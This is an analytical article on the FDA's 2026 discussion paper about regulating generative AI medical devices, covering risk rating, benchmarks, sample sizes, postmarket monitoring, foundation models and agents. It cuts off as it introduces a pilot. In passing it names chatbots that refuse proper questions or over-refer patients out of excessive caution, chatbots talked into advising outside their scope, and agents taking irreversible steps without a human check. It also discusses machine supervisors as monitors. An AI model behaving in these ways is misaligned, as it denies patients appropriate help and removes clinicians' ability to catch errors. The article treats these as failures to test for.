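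The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper isn't draft or final guidance, proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations about evidence in future marketing submissions. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses. Following the paper therefore gives a company no assurance, and reviewers can't require anyone to follow it.

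Many in the industry had expected draft guidance at this point, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency wanted the responses to "inform the development of future guidance". CDRH's 13-month schedule for the draft is too short for it to start over, so the detailed parts of the paper, on rating risk and on types of test, will probably appear in the draft in some form. On sample sizes, the FDA mostly asks for advice.

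### The meeting in November 2024

The FDA traces the paper to a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 20 and 21 November 2024. The agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing document for the committee, explains why generative AI models are hard to regulate. Their training datasets are often so large that developers can't know everything in them. A chatbot that accepts free text could suggest diagnoses for a combination of symptoms, laboratory results and history that never came up during its development. It may also hallucinate, meaning it produces false content, some of which will look authentic.

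The legal difficulty was determining a product's intended use. If a company can't define the limits of what its product can do, the FDA can't easily decide what the product is for or how to classify it.

Participants in the meeting didn't agree on a remedy. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, compared two of the letters that followed. AdvaMed thought the existing framework was probably sufficient and saw no case for new rules until someone found a gap in it. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to adapt premarket evaluation significantly, with standardized testing protocols and performance benchmarks for specific clinical tasks. Covington expects the FDA to keep its current standard of evidence, as AdvaMed would like, but many of the methods proposed in the 2026 paper are closer to what the radiologists requested.

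### Two axes of risk

The FDA rates a software function by what it does and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the activity axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
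3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. The consequence axis runs from limited to severe, and risk is highest when a fully autonomous function could cause severe harm.

The table places three hypothetical products on the grid. The skin advice and stroke treatment are based on the FDA's own examples.

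| Product | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that recommends hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Action-directing information | Limited | Low |
| Software that drafts a radiology report for a radiologist to check and sign | Supervised action, or possibly action-directing information | Severe if it misses a bleed | Fairly high |
| Software that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke patient by itself | Fully autonomous action | Severe | Highest |

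The chatbot tells a patient what to do, but a mistake would usually cause only a few more days of itching. If the same chatbot advised patients on their insulin dose, it would stay at the same point on the activity axis but move far up the other axis, because a mistake could do much more harm. The stroke software is dangerous because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke came from a bleed. Software that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be just as autonomous but much less risky.

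The report-writing tool is harder to classify because assigning a diagnosis counts as an action, but a draft that the radiologist can rewrite looks more like information.

The risk also depends on who uses the device. A specialist may notice an error that a generalist would miss, and a patient may have no way to check the output. For the same reason, the FDA may rate measurement functions higher on the consequence axis, even if they only display a number.

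Conversations complicate the rating because a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. The FDA would consider how such conversations realistically develop, and it doesn't accept that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction less directive. It also counts excessive caution as a harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 20 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room catches all 20 heart attacks, but it also sends 980 people who aren't having one.

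Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The comparison is helpful, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the device makes an error, and the activity axis reflects only the chance that somebody will catch one. If the report-writing software makes a serious error in one report out of 100 and radiologists catch nine out of ten, a serious error reaches the patient in one report out of 1,000. If radiologists come to trust the software and catch only half, the figure rises to five in 1,000, though the product's position on the grid hasn't changed.

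A company can also reduce the risk by giving the generative model less to do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, the patient follow-up company, through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. A language model talks to the patient, but the medical decisions come from a fixed protocol and clinicians supervise the result. This clearance is hard to reconcile with the government's statement in September 2026 that no authorized device used generative AI. The FDA may not regard the model as integral to the device, but Innolitics calls the function "LLM-enabled", which would make UpDoc's product the first generative one on the market.

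### Why a sample of cases may not be enough

Software makers usually test a device on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA is concerned that for generative devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The range is large. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers, and free text has far more. But size alone doesn't make a sample unreliable. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million, if the pollster picks the voters at random. The maker of the lung scan reader can come reasonably close to a random sample by collecting scans from several hospitals, because next year's scans will mostly resemble them.

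The maker of a new chatbot has nothing comparable to sample from, because nobody knows what people will type into it, and they will type different things once they learn what it can do. Its answers also vary from run to run, and an expert has to judge each one. The FDA's conclusion holds more for these reasons than because of the number of possibilities.

Medical licensing has a similar problem, since no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet. Licensing bodies instead test knowledge and judgment, and new doctors then practice under supervision. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported that the FDA is considering a similar "competency-based approach" for devices. The company would first test the device on benchmarks, which are roughly equivalent to board exams, and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions.

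Exams work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how to treat a heart attack will almost certainly not invent a blood test result, so examiners don't need to check for that. A language model can pass the same exam and still invent the result. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of competence than a person's, and its tests have to cover many things that examiners take for granted in people.

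### Ten things to benchmark

Benchmarking here means running reusable, non-clinical tests on the finished device. A foundation model's own scores wouldn't be enough, because the prompts, information sources, safety filters and user interface that the company adds all affect the output. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use the ones that suit its product's intended use and risk. The failures in the table are illustrations.

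| Area | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Reassures a patient whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Lets a user talk it into advising on another disease, or refuses a proper question |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Presents outdated advice with confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Overlooks a drug interaction |
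| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settles on a diagnosis before asking about recent travel |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Gets a child's dose wrong for the child's weight |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses words the patient doesn't understand |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Changes its advice when the user rephrases the question |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Misunderstands people with a strong accent |
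| Agents only | Acting in several steps | Takes an irreversible step without a human check |

The company would fix its methods and pass marks in advance. Experts independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer would grade the answers, using criteria based on clinical guidelines or approved by other experts. The grader could be a language model if it met the same standard of independence.

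Public benchmarks are inexpensive, but the FDA points out three weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions during training, the best models may all score close to 100%, and the questions may not resemble the device's real work. An independent organization could address the first weakness by keeping a set of test cases secret, and the FDA asks whether outsiders should do this or even run some of the tests. AdvaMed objected in its 2025 letter that outside laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand a product well enough to evaluate it. That is a reasonable objection to having a laboratory judge the whole device, but a weak one to having it keep test cases secret.

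Companies could also test devices on simulated patients, which are useful for rare emergencies. But a device may do well with them because they explain themselves more clearly than sick people do. The FDA asks how companies should account for such differences.

### What MAI-DxO's scores leave open

A recent study gives an idea of how much a good benchmark can establish. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

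These results are impressive and cover more than medical knowledge, because the system had to decide what to ask. They would count strongly in its favor on two of the ten elements, knowledge and gathering information.

But the simulated cases don't include patients who forget to mention a drug, understate how much they drink or give up halfway through the questions. The scores also don't measure how well a doctor and the system work together. A doctor might reject the system's correct diagnoses and accept its wrong ones. The comparison with generalists also slightly favors the system on the hardest cases, since in practice a generalist would call a specialist.

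The percentages also count every wrong diagnosis equally. MAI-DxO was wrong in one emergency case out of five. Some of those errors might have delayed the right treatment by an hour, and others might have sent home a patient who needed surgery. To rate the risk of a device, the FDA would need to know how many errors of each kind it made.

### Confirming performance in the clinic

The FDA lists five ways to fill such gaps and doesn't think every device needs the most demanding one, a prospective study.

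In a **retrospective evaluation**, the company runs the device on real inputs from past patients. This works well for the report writer, because the old scans haven't changed and the hospital often knows what the patient turned out to have. It works badly for a chatbot, because the record contains no answer to a question that the chatbot asks but the original doctor didn't.

**Shadow deployment** means connecting the device to a live workflow but hiding its output from the people providing care. The company can learn, at little risk to anyone, whether the device works with current patients, a new scanner or missing data, but not how the output affects doctors, because they never see it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of products for which such evidence would be enough.

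Trained actors can play **standardized patients**. An actor can tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, repeat the conversation with small changes, and withhold information unless the chatbot asks for it. A company should find out how its product responds before a real patient in that condition uses it. But actors can only test situations that someone has thought to script, and these tests can't show how often a problem will occur among real users.

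In **clinician adjudication**, qualified clinicians grade the device's output for real cases. This suits long texts that can be good or bad in many ways. But the graders may disagree, and they may prefer a fluent report to an accurate one. They may also be influenced by knowing which reports came from the software. Their grades measure whether the output meets professional standards, not whether it helps patients.

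Only a **prospective study**, in which people use the device and researchers follow what happens, can directly show its effect on decisions and health. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The study can easily be too small to detect rare harm. Innolitics ranks the five methods by rigor, but a higher-ranked method doesn't always give better evidence. A trial with 200 ordinary patients may include no suicidal ones, whereas actors can play a suicidal patient 200 times.

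The company also has to decide what to compare the device with. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA's options include a clinical reference standard, the consensus of a panel of clinicians, and typical performance in real practice. The FDA also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This would help products for people with no doctor nearby. But people who do have a doctor might use the product too, and for them it could be worse than the care they would otherwise get.

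For a device that assists a professional, the FDA suggests testing the person and the software together. In the earlier example, this would show whether radiologists catch nine errors out of ten or only half.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Serious errors are hard to measure because good devices make few of them. If the maker of the report writer has experts check its reports on 300 independent cases and they find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero.

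If the device makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the company sees no serious errors in 300 cases, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim a much lower limit.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a clean result in 300 cases | Chance of a clean result in 3,000 cases |
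|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 22% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

As a rule of thumb, if the experts find no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is three divided by the number of cases. To support a rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If the experts find one, the company needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. At a million reports a year, a 0.1% rate would still mean 1,000 serious errors.

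The cases have to be independent. Running 300 scans through the software ten times each produces 3,000 reports, but if the software tends to fail on the same scans every time, the company has learned little more than it would from 300. The sample also has to reflect actual use, or the limit applies only to the kind of cases the company collected. A limit for all patients doesn't cover each subgroup. If one patient in ten is a child, 3,000 cases include about 300 children, so the company can claim a rate below 0.1% overall but only below 1% for children.

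Grading is probably the main cost. If two radiologists spend ten minutes each on every report, 3,000 reports take 1,000 hours. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, wants language models to do most of the grading. In its example, people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, and the company trains a model on those grades to grade the rest.

This could save a lot of work, but at a serious error rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 reports would contain only about one such error, too few to show whether the grader catches them. The company would have to plant errors and count how many the grader finds. If it finds 90%, a clean result on 3,000 reports would support an upper limit on the serious error rate of about 0.11% instead of 0.1%. But real errors may be harder for the grader to catch than planted ones, especially if the grader and the device run on similar models with similar blind spots.

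The FDA acknowledges that companies may not be able to choose sample sizes in the traditional way and asks how they should choose them instead. Lenz considers this the main difficulty with clinical confirmation, because the methods have precedents in other types of device.

### Objections to the risk grid

Some of the disagreement over the paper, in the 500-odd comments and elsewhere, is about what the grid should decide.

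Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how positions on the grid correspond to device classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, worries that the grid could become an unofficial classification system. The Chamber has the better legal argument, because the FDA can't replace the legal tests for a device's class and for the 510(k) route with a diagram in a guidance document.

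Covington's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. The FDA says testing should increase with risk but doesn't say how much each part of the grid requires. The maker of the report writer can't tell whether shadow deployment would be enough or a prospective study is needed, and the difference could determine whether a start-up can afford to develop the product. The draft guidance could specify how much testing is required without changing the classes.

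Which products belong on the grid is also unclear. Crowell & Moring advises companies to look again at tools they had considered outside the FDA's reach. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't change the policy on decision support software. A company whose product met the January 2026 criteria therefore has no new legal reason to worry.

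The Chamber wants objective criteria for placing a product on each axis, so that two reviewers would place it the same way. It also wants no sharp jumps, where a slight difference in wording leads to far heavier requirements and companies design their products around the boundary. These requests conflict because clear boundaries create the jumps. The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, which avoids jumps but leaves more to each reviewer's judgment. Worked examples from many areas of medicine, which the Chamber also requests, would probably help more than a stricter definition.

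The Chamber also argues that a device shouldn't be rated riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, since a doctor will see the patient using the first tool before any treatment changes. The FDA has said only that use by patients may increase the risk, so the two positions are compatible.

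### Objections to competency testing

Lenz argues that the FDA skipped a step because it wants companies to set pass marks in advance but doesn't explain how to write requirements for a device whose output varies. Device makers normally start with requirements and derive the pass marks from them.

Choosing a comparator only partly answers this. If radiologists make serious errors in 1% of reports, the company could aim to do at least as well, and 300 cases without a serious error would just about support the claim. If the FDA wanted a rate of 0.1%, the company would need ten times as many cases. But a single rate is too crude when errors differ so much in kind. A device that makes fewer errors than radiologists might still make some that no radiologist would, such as describing an organ the patient had removed years ago. Somebody has to decide which errors are unacceptable however rare they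 are, and the FDA is better placed to do that than each company separately.

Lenz also doubts that the new terms are useful, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. Companies will have to file the results under the old names in their quality systems anyway.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of the specific tasks in the intended use, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. In practice the difference is small, since the FDA would choose benchmarks by intended use, and both tasks are already among its ten elements. But the Chamber is right about the word, because a patient who hears that the government has found an AI "competent" may trust it with questions that nobody tested.

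Groups representing doctors and other providers are more concerned with who does the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is hard to dispute for testing before sale, since a clinic can't run 3,000 graded cases and doesn't control the prompts or the model.

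Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and expect confusion among regulators. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. The doubts seem weakest for testing before sale. Software for diagnosing or treating disease can be a device even if doctors used to do that job, and the FDA can already ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. Lenz also thinks the premarket proposals fit within existing processes.

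The authority question is harder for a fully autonomous device. The FDA could find that software safely prescribes antibiotics for strep throat, but authorizing the software wouldn't make it a licensed prescriber. State law would still determine whether a pharmacist may fill the prescription.

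## The same discussion paper: monitoring after sale, outside models and agents

No test before sale can cover everything people will ask of a generative device, and the device may change after sale. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA therefore asks whether it should sometimes "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Innolitics, the consultancy that sells testing for such devices, thinks this idea could have more impact than anything else in the paper.

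### Less evidence before sale, more after it

Suppose the FDA authorized the report-writing software after 300 clean test cases, which support a serious error rate below about 1%. If the company then had experts review 100 real reports a week and they found no serious errors, it would take 27 weeks to reach a total of 3,000 clean cases, which support a rate below 0.1%. Until then, the FDA would be accepting the weaker evidence while hospitals paid for the software.

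The true rate of serious errors could be close to 1%. The reviewers would then probably find an error within two weeks, but hospitals that produced 20,000 reports a week would get about 200 serious errors a week until the company acted. A gradual launch, at 500 reports a week, would reduce that to about five.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch. Companies have to pay for it before they earn anything, and some could go bankrupt. Monitoring follows the version that people use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to monitor its device anyway, so it thinks the trade would save companies money while giving the FDA more evidence.

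Much of this is right, especially for rare errors and for products that change often. But it leaves out the company's weaker incentive to gather evidence after sale. A company has to produce evidence before it can earn anything from a product. Once the product is on sale, the company earns money whether or not it monitors carefully, and careful monitoring may reveal problems, so the FDA would have to make monitoring hard to neglect.

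The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to both keep rigorous premarket review and strengthen surveillance after sale, according to Targeted News Service.

### What the FDA could enforce

The FDA has suggested something like this before. In its guidance on weighing benefits and risks in premarket approval and De Novo reviews, CDRH said that data collected after sale may allow it to authorize a device even if questions about effectiveness remain. Lenz writes that CDRH has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that if it does so for generative devices, it might do the same for other types. Makers of those other devices would certainly ask for the same treatment, so CDRH has a reason to be careful.

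Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. The current quality regulation requires manufacturers to verify a device again after release if they change its design. A generative device can get worse without any design change, for instance if doctors start using it for different patients, so the regulation may need updating too.

This is less of a problem for a new type of device, because the FDA can already require monitoring in a De Novo decision or a premarket approval. If the first report-writing software is authorized through De Novo, the agency could set monitoring rules for it and its later competitors without waiting for Congress.

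It is less clear what the FDA could do if the monitoring data arrived late or were inconclusive. To make the trade credible, the agency would have to be willing to take a product off the market because the original uncertainty remained, even if hospitals had come to depend on it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates."

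### Three ways to watch a device

According to Crowell & Moring, a monitoring program could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and tracking signs of degradation.

A company can repeat its benchmarks to check that the device still reaches the pass marks it met before sale. It can do this on a schedule and after any change to the model, prompts, information sources or safety filters. This is a good way to detect changes in the software, but it can't detect changes in the patients or in how doctors use the product, because the test cases stay the same.

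Independent clinicians can find those changes by reviewing real inputs and outputs, including user questions that nobody thought to test. Their time is expensive, though, and a reviewer with only the scan and the report can spot a missed bleed but can't tell what happened to the patient.

Tracking degradation is cheaper and can run all the time. The company looks for changes in the patients, the incoming data or the parts of the model, such as a sudden rise in scans from a new make of scanner. It could also log how heavily radiologists edit the drafts. More editing would suggest that the drafts have got worse, but less editing could mean either that they have improved or that radiologists have stopped reading them carefully.

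The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. It recognizes that these agents would need evaluation too, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics proposed a version of this to the FDA's advisory committee in November 2024. A large model would generate synthetic test cases for each hospital, and every night the company would compare the device's outputs with automatically generated answers. This would find some problems within a day. But it would be a poor replacement for looking at real reports, because how closely the synthetic cases resemble a hospital's patients depends on how accurately the model represents them.

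### When the error rate doubles

Reviewing a sample is slower than one might expect. Suppose the report-writing software makes serious errors in 2% of its reports. Clinicians review 100 randomly chosen reports a week, and the company investigates if they find six or more with serious errors. They find two in an average week, but chance alone produces six or more in about 1.5% of weeks, or one false alarm about every 15 months.

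Then the error rate rises to 4%. The clinicians now find an average of four errors a week, but the alarm requires six. They find six or more in about 21% of weeks, so the company needs nearly five weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.21) to detect the rise. The chance that ten weeks pass without an alarm is 9%. If hospitals produce 20,000 reports a week, the rise adds 400 serious errors a week, or an average of about 1,900 before the alarm.

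| Reports reviewed per week | Alarm set at | Weeks with a false alarm | Weeks that catch the rise | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 errors | 1.5% | 21% | 4.7 weeks |
| 100 | 5 errors | 5% | 37% | 2.7 weeks |
| 400 | 15 errors | 1.6% | 64% | 1.6 weeks |

If the alarm is set at five errors, the company finds the problem sooner but gets a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Staff who investigate several false alarms a year may start to take them less seriously. Reviewing 400 reports works much better, but at 20 minutes of radiologists' time per report, it takes 133 hours a week instead of 33. The company could also add up the errors over several weeks, which usually reveals a small, lasting rise somewhat earlier with the same number of reviewers.

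These figures assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they overlook one in four, a true rate of 4% looks like 3%, and they will report six or more errors in only about 8% of weeks. The figures also assume that the rise affects all customers. If the rate doubles only at one hospital that produces 5% of the reports, the weekly sample will include about five reports from that hospital, so the company will almost certainly miss the problem.

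### What the FDA heard in 2025

The FDA had already heard a good deal of disagreement about who should pay for those hours. In September 2025, it asked for comments on measuring the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including generative ones. According to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources, how people interact with the AI, and what should trigger a new assessment.

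MedTech Dive reported more than 100 replies. The trade association AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements. It argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance after sale, and that duplicative or prescriptive new rules could harm patient safety and innovation. Another trade association, MDMA, wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that locked models may not need any, because they don't change by themselves, while models that keep learning from new data might.

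AdvaMed is right that no single method suits every device. Software that removes noise from an image, for example, doesn't need weekly review by a panel of radiologists. MDMA's distinction is much less convincing, because a locked model's performance can still drift when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, also notes that the FDA had not approved any continuously learning device as of November 2024, so a monitoring rule limited to such devices would have covered nothing on the US market at the time.

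The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to monitor their AI products after sale. It asked the FDA to set requirements based on risk, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, and to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reporting. The association argued that hospitals often can't see why a model gave a particular answer, and that some rural hospitals don't have the staff to monitor AI at all. It asked the agency to concentrate on products that diagnose or treat disease and to leave administrative tools and decision support alone. The American College of Surgeons also supported monitoring after sale, provided that vendors, not surgeons, were responsible for it.

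Patients raised problems that a count of serious errors would miss. Andrea Downing, president of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when a device goes wrong, patients face extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Downing wanted evaluations to include these burdens. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic condition, asked that companies tell patients when AI is involved in a decision about their care and when a model has been updated.

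### A model that belongs to somebody else

Noyes's last request assumes that the manufacturer knows when the model has changed, but a company that rents a foundation model may not. The FDA would evaluate the finished device and hold its manufacturer responsible for it, but the supplier may decide which questions the model won't answer, how it formats its answers and which version is running. The manufacturer may also know little about the model's training data or weaknesses, which Helsedirektoratet says can make it hard to ensure that a device is safe.

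The FDA's main idea here is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its marketing submission. FDA reviewers could read the file, but the supplier wouldn't have to show it to the device maker or the public. If ten companies built devices on the same model, the supplier would have to describe it only once.

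The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on healthcare benchmarks and in patient subgroups, and its safety filters. It could also record the supplier's commitments to announce updates and whether logs are available for an audit. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to prove that their own products are safe and effective.

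In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the way the FDA handles drug capsules. A capsule maker may not want to reveal its recipe to a drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but it makes the file sound more informative than it would be. A chemist can learn most of what matters about a capsule from its ingredients, while nobody can predict how a model will describe a particular scan from its architecture and training data.

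The bigger weakness is that suppliers don't have to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks a good file could help a supplier attract device makers as customers. This seems plausible if several suppliers are competing for that business and the FDA noticeably speeds up reviews of devices that cite a file. A supplier that earns most of its money elsewhere might not bother.

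The file also wouldn't help the device maker much. The maker would still have to assess the product's risks, write its labeling and investigate complaints without knowing what the reviewers know. And if the supplier releases a new version of the model without updating the file, reviewers could be reading about a version the device no longer uses.

### Contracts and nightly tests

The maker therefore needs its own ways to find out about changes. The FDA asks what could help, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for the right to stay on a particular version, notice of updates, audit rights, help with incidents and a plan for losing access to the model. Of these, the right to stay on one version is probably the most valuable.

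A start-up with three hospital customers can ask a large AI company for audit rights in its contract, but it probably won't have the bargaining power to get them. It can still test the model itself. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a standard test every night would be enough to detect when a cloud supplier changes its model without notice.

A nightly test would catch large changes. If a scan reader always gives the same answer to the same image, one different answer would prove that something had changed. A generative model may word its report differently every night, so the company has to compare scores instead of texts, and a slightly lower score could be due to chance. The test could also miss a change that affects only rare conditions, because it may include few or no cases of them. And it can only detect a change after the supplier has made it. If the supplier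 updates the model an hour after a midnight test, doctors will use the new version all day before the next test.

After finding a change, the company has to decide whether it may keep selling the product. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to an authorization before the change takes effect. A change plan could cover some cases in between, but only if the company can foresee the changes.

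A sensible rule would depend on both the risk and the test results. If a product that explains blood tests to doctors passes all its benchmarks on the new version, a note in the records may be enough. For software that adjusts insulin doses, the FDA might want to see the results before the change takes effect. But it can't do that if the supplier has already made the change, so for the riskiest products it may have to require a version that the supplier can't alter. That would rule out some cheap and convenient ways of renting a model.

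### Agents that act in several steps

An agent is a generative system that can plan a task, carry it out over several steps and use outside tools such as a hospital's record system. Many agents in health care write notes, coordinate appointments or contact patients, so they don't fall under device law. An agent is more likely to be a device if it controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action.

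The FDA doesn't propose a separate framework for agents. It asks whether they need additional tests or oversight because they act independently, use tools and give people fewer chances to step in. It also asks how these features should affect the pass marks. According to Innolitics, the benchmark element for agents covers human checks before irreversible steps, staying within safe limits while planning, and recognizing tool errors.

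Errors add up over several steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete a 10-step task without error only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a 20-step task about 82%. A good agent will correct some of its mistakes and do better. But an agent can also do worse than its score on separate steps suggests, because later steps may rely on an earlier mistake.

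For example, a hypothetical agent follows up on blood tests for patients with heart failure. It reads the potassium result, changes the dose of a drug, tells the pharmacy, books another test and sends the patient a message. One day it reads the result of a different patient with the same name. Every later step may be a reasonable response to that number. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would pass most of them, so the company should also test whole tasks and plant errors in the early steps.

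This agent also mixes regulated and unregulated work. It books the test, which is administrative, and changes the dose, which is a medical action. The FDA could regulate only the part that changes doses, but the patient's safety depends on how that part works with the others. Asking a doctor to approve the new dose would remove much of the risk, as long as the screen shows the doctor whose result the agent used.

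An agent's tools also make monitoring harder. If the hospital updates its record system and swaps two fields, the agent's behavior can change even if nobody has modified the agent or its model. The company's nightly test wouldn't detect the change unless it ran through the hospital's own system. Manufacturers will therefore need more cooperation from hospitals for agents than for software that only reads images.

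### Who should be responsible

Well before the 2026 paper, panel members at an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative devices debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, RAPS reported. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance was probably more important than national because "value sets are often local."

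In the discussion paper, the FDA asks how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. Provider groups want technology companies to take responsibility, as Vaidya reported in October.

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. According to Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, it has also published a framework on agents and another on legal liability for clinical AI, in which it asks for clear accountability. Doctors have an interest in clear rules because, without them, a radiologist who signs a report written by software may not learn who is responsible until a patient sues.

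The provider groups' argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools is weaker after sale than before it, because no one party has all the information:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Test results, complaints and any data that hospitals share | Prompts, safety filters, labeling and choice of model |
| Model supplier | Training data and planned updates | The model |
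| Hospital | Patients' records and later diagnoses | How staff use the device |
| Doctor | The patient and the output for that patient | Whether to act on the output |

The device maker can't tell how many bleeds its software missed unless hospitals report which patients had one. So hospitals can't leave monitoring entirely to manufacturers, even if manufacturers design it and pay for it. Kellie Owens, the medical ethicist, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers such as New York University's already do a lot of internal checking of AI tools. A small rural hospital can't do the same, but it could send its results to the manufacturer, which could combine them with results from similar hospitals and find problems that no single hospital could detect.

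The FDA has little direct power over anyone except the manufacturer. Its quality rules generally apply to companies that make finished devices, not to those that supply parts, and it doesn't tell doctors how to practice. In most cases it would have to reach suppliers and hospitals through the manufacturer. For example, it could expect a company to have a data agreement with its customers before relying on their data in a monitoring plan.

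The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has members on several sides of this dispute, including device makers, foundation model suppliers and health systems. In its October letter, it asked for controls after sale in proportion to a device's risk, and for rules that account for clinicians' oversight and what is feasible for providers. It also wanted the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it.

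That is a reasonable way to rate risk, but it conflicts with what the provider groups want. If the FDA asks for less evidence because a radiologist checks every report, the radiologist becomes one of the product's safety features and will probably get some of the blame when an error reaches a patient. A manufacturer that benefits from this check should have to measure how well it works, before and after sale. It could compare the software's drafts with the signed reports and have independent reviewers count the serious errors the radiologists left in.

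## The TEMPO pilot: generative AI used by patients before authorization

Some Medicare patients with depression or anxiety can already get therapy by phone from a generative AI system that the FDA hasn't authorized. They get it through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), in which CDRH lets selected companies offer a device and collect the evidence for authorization while patients use it.

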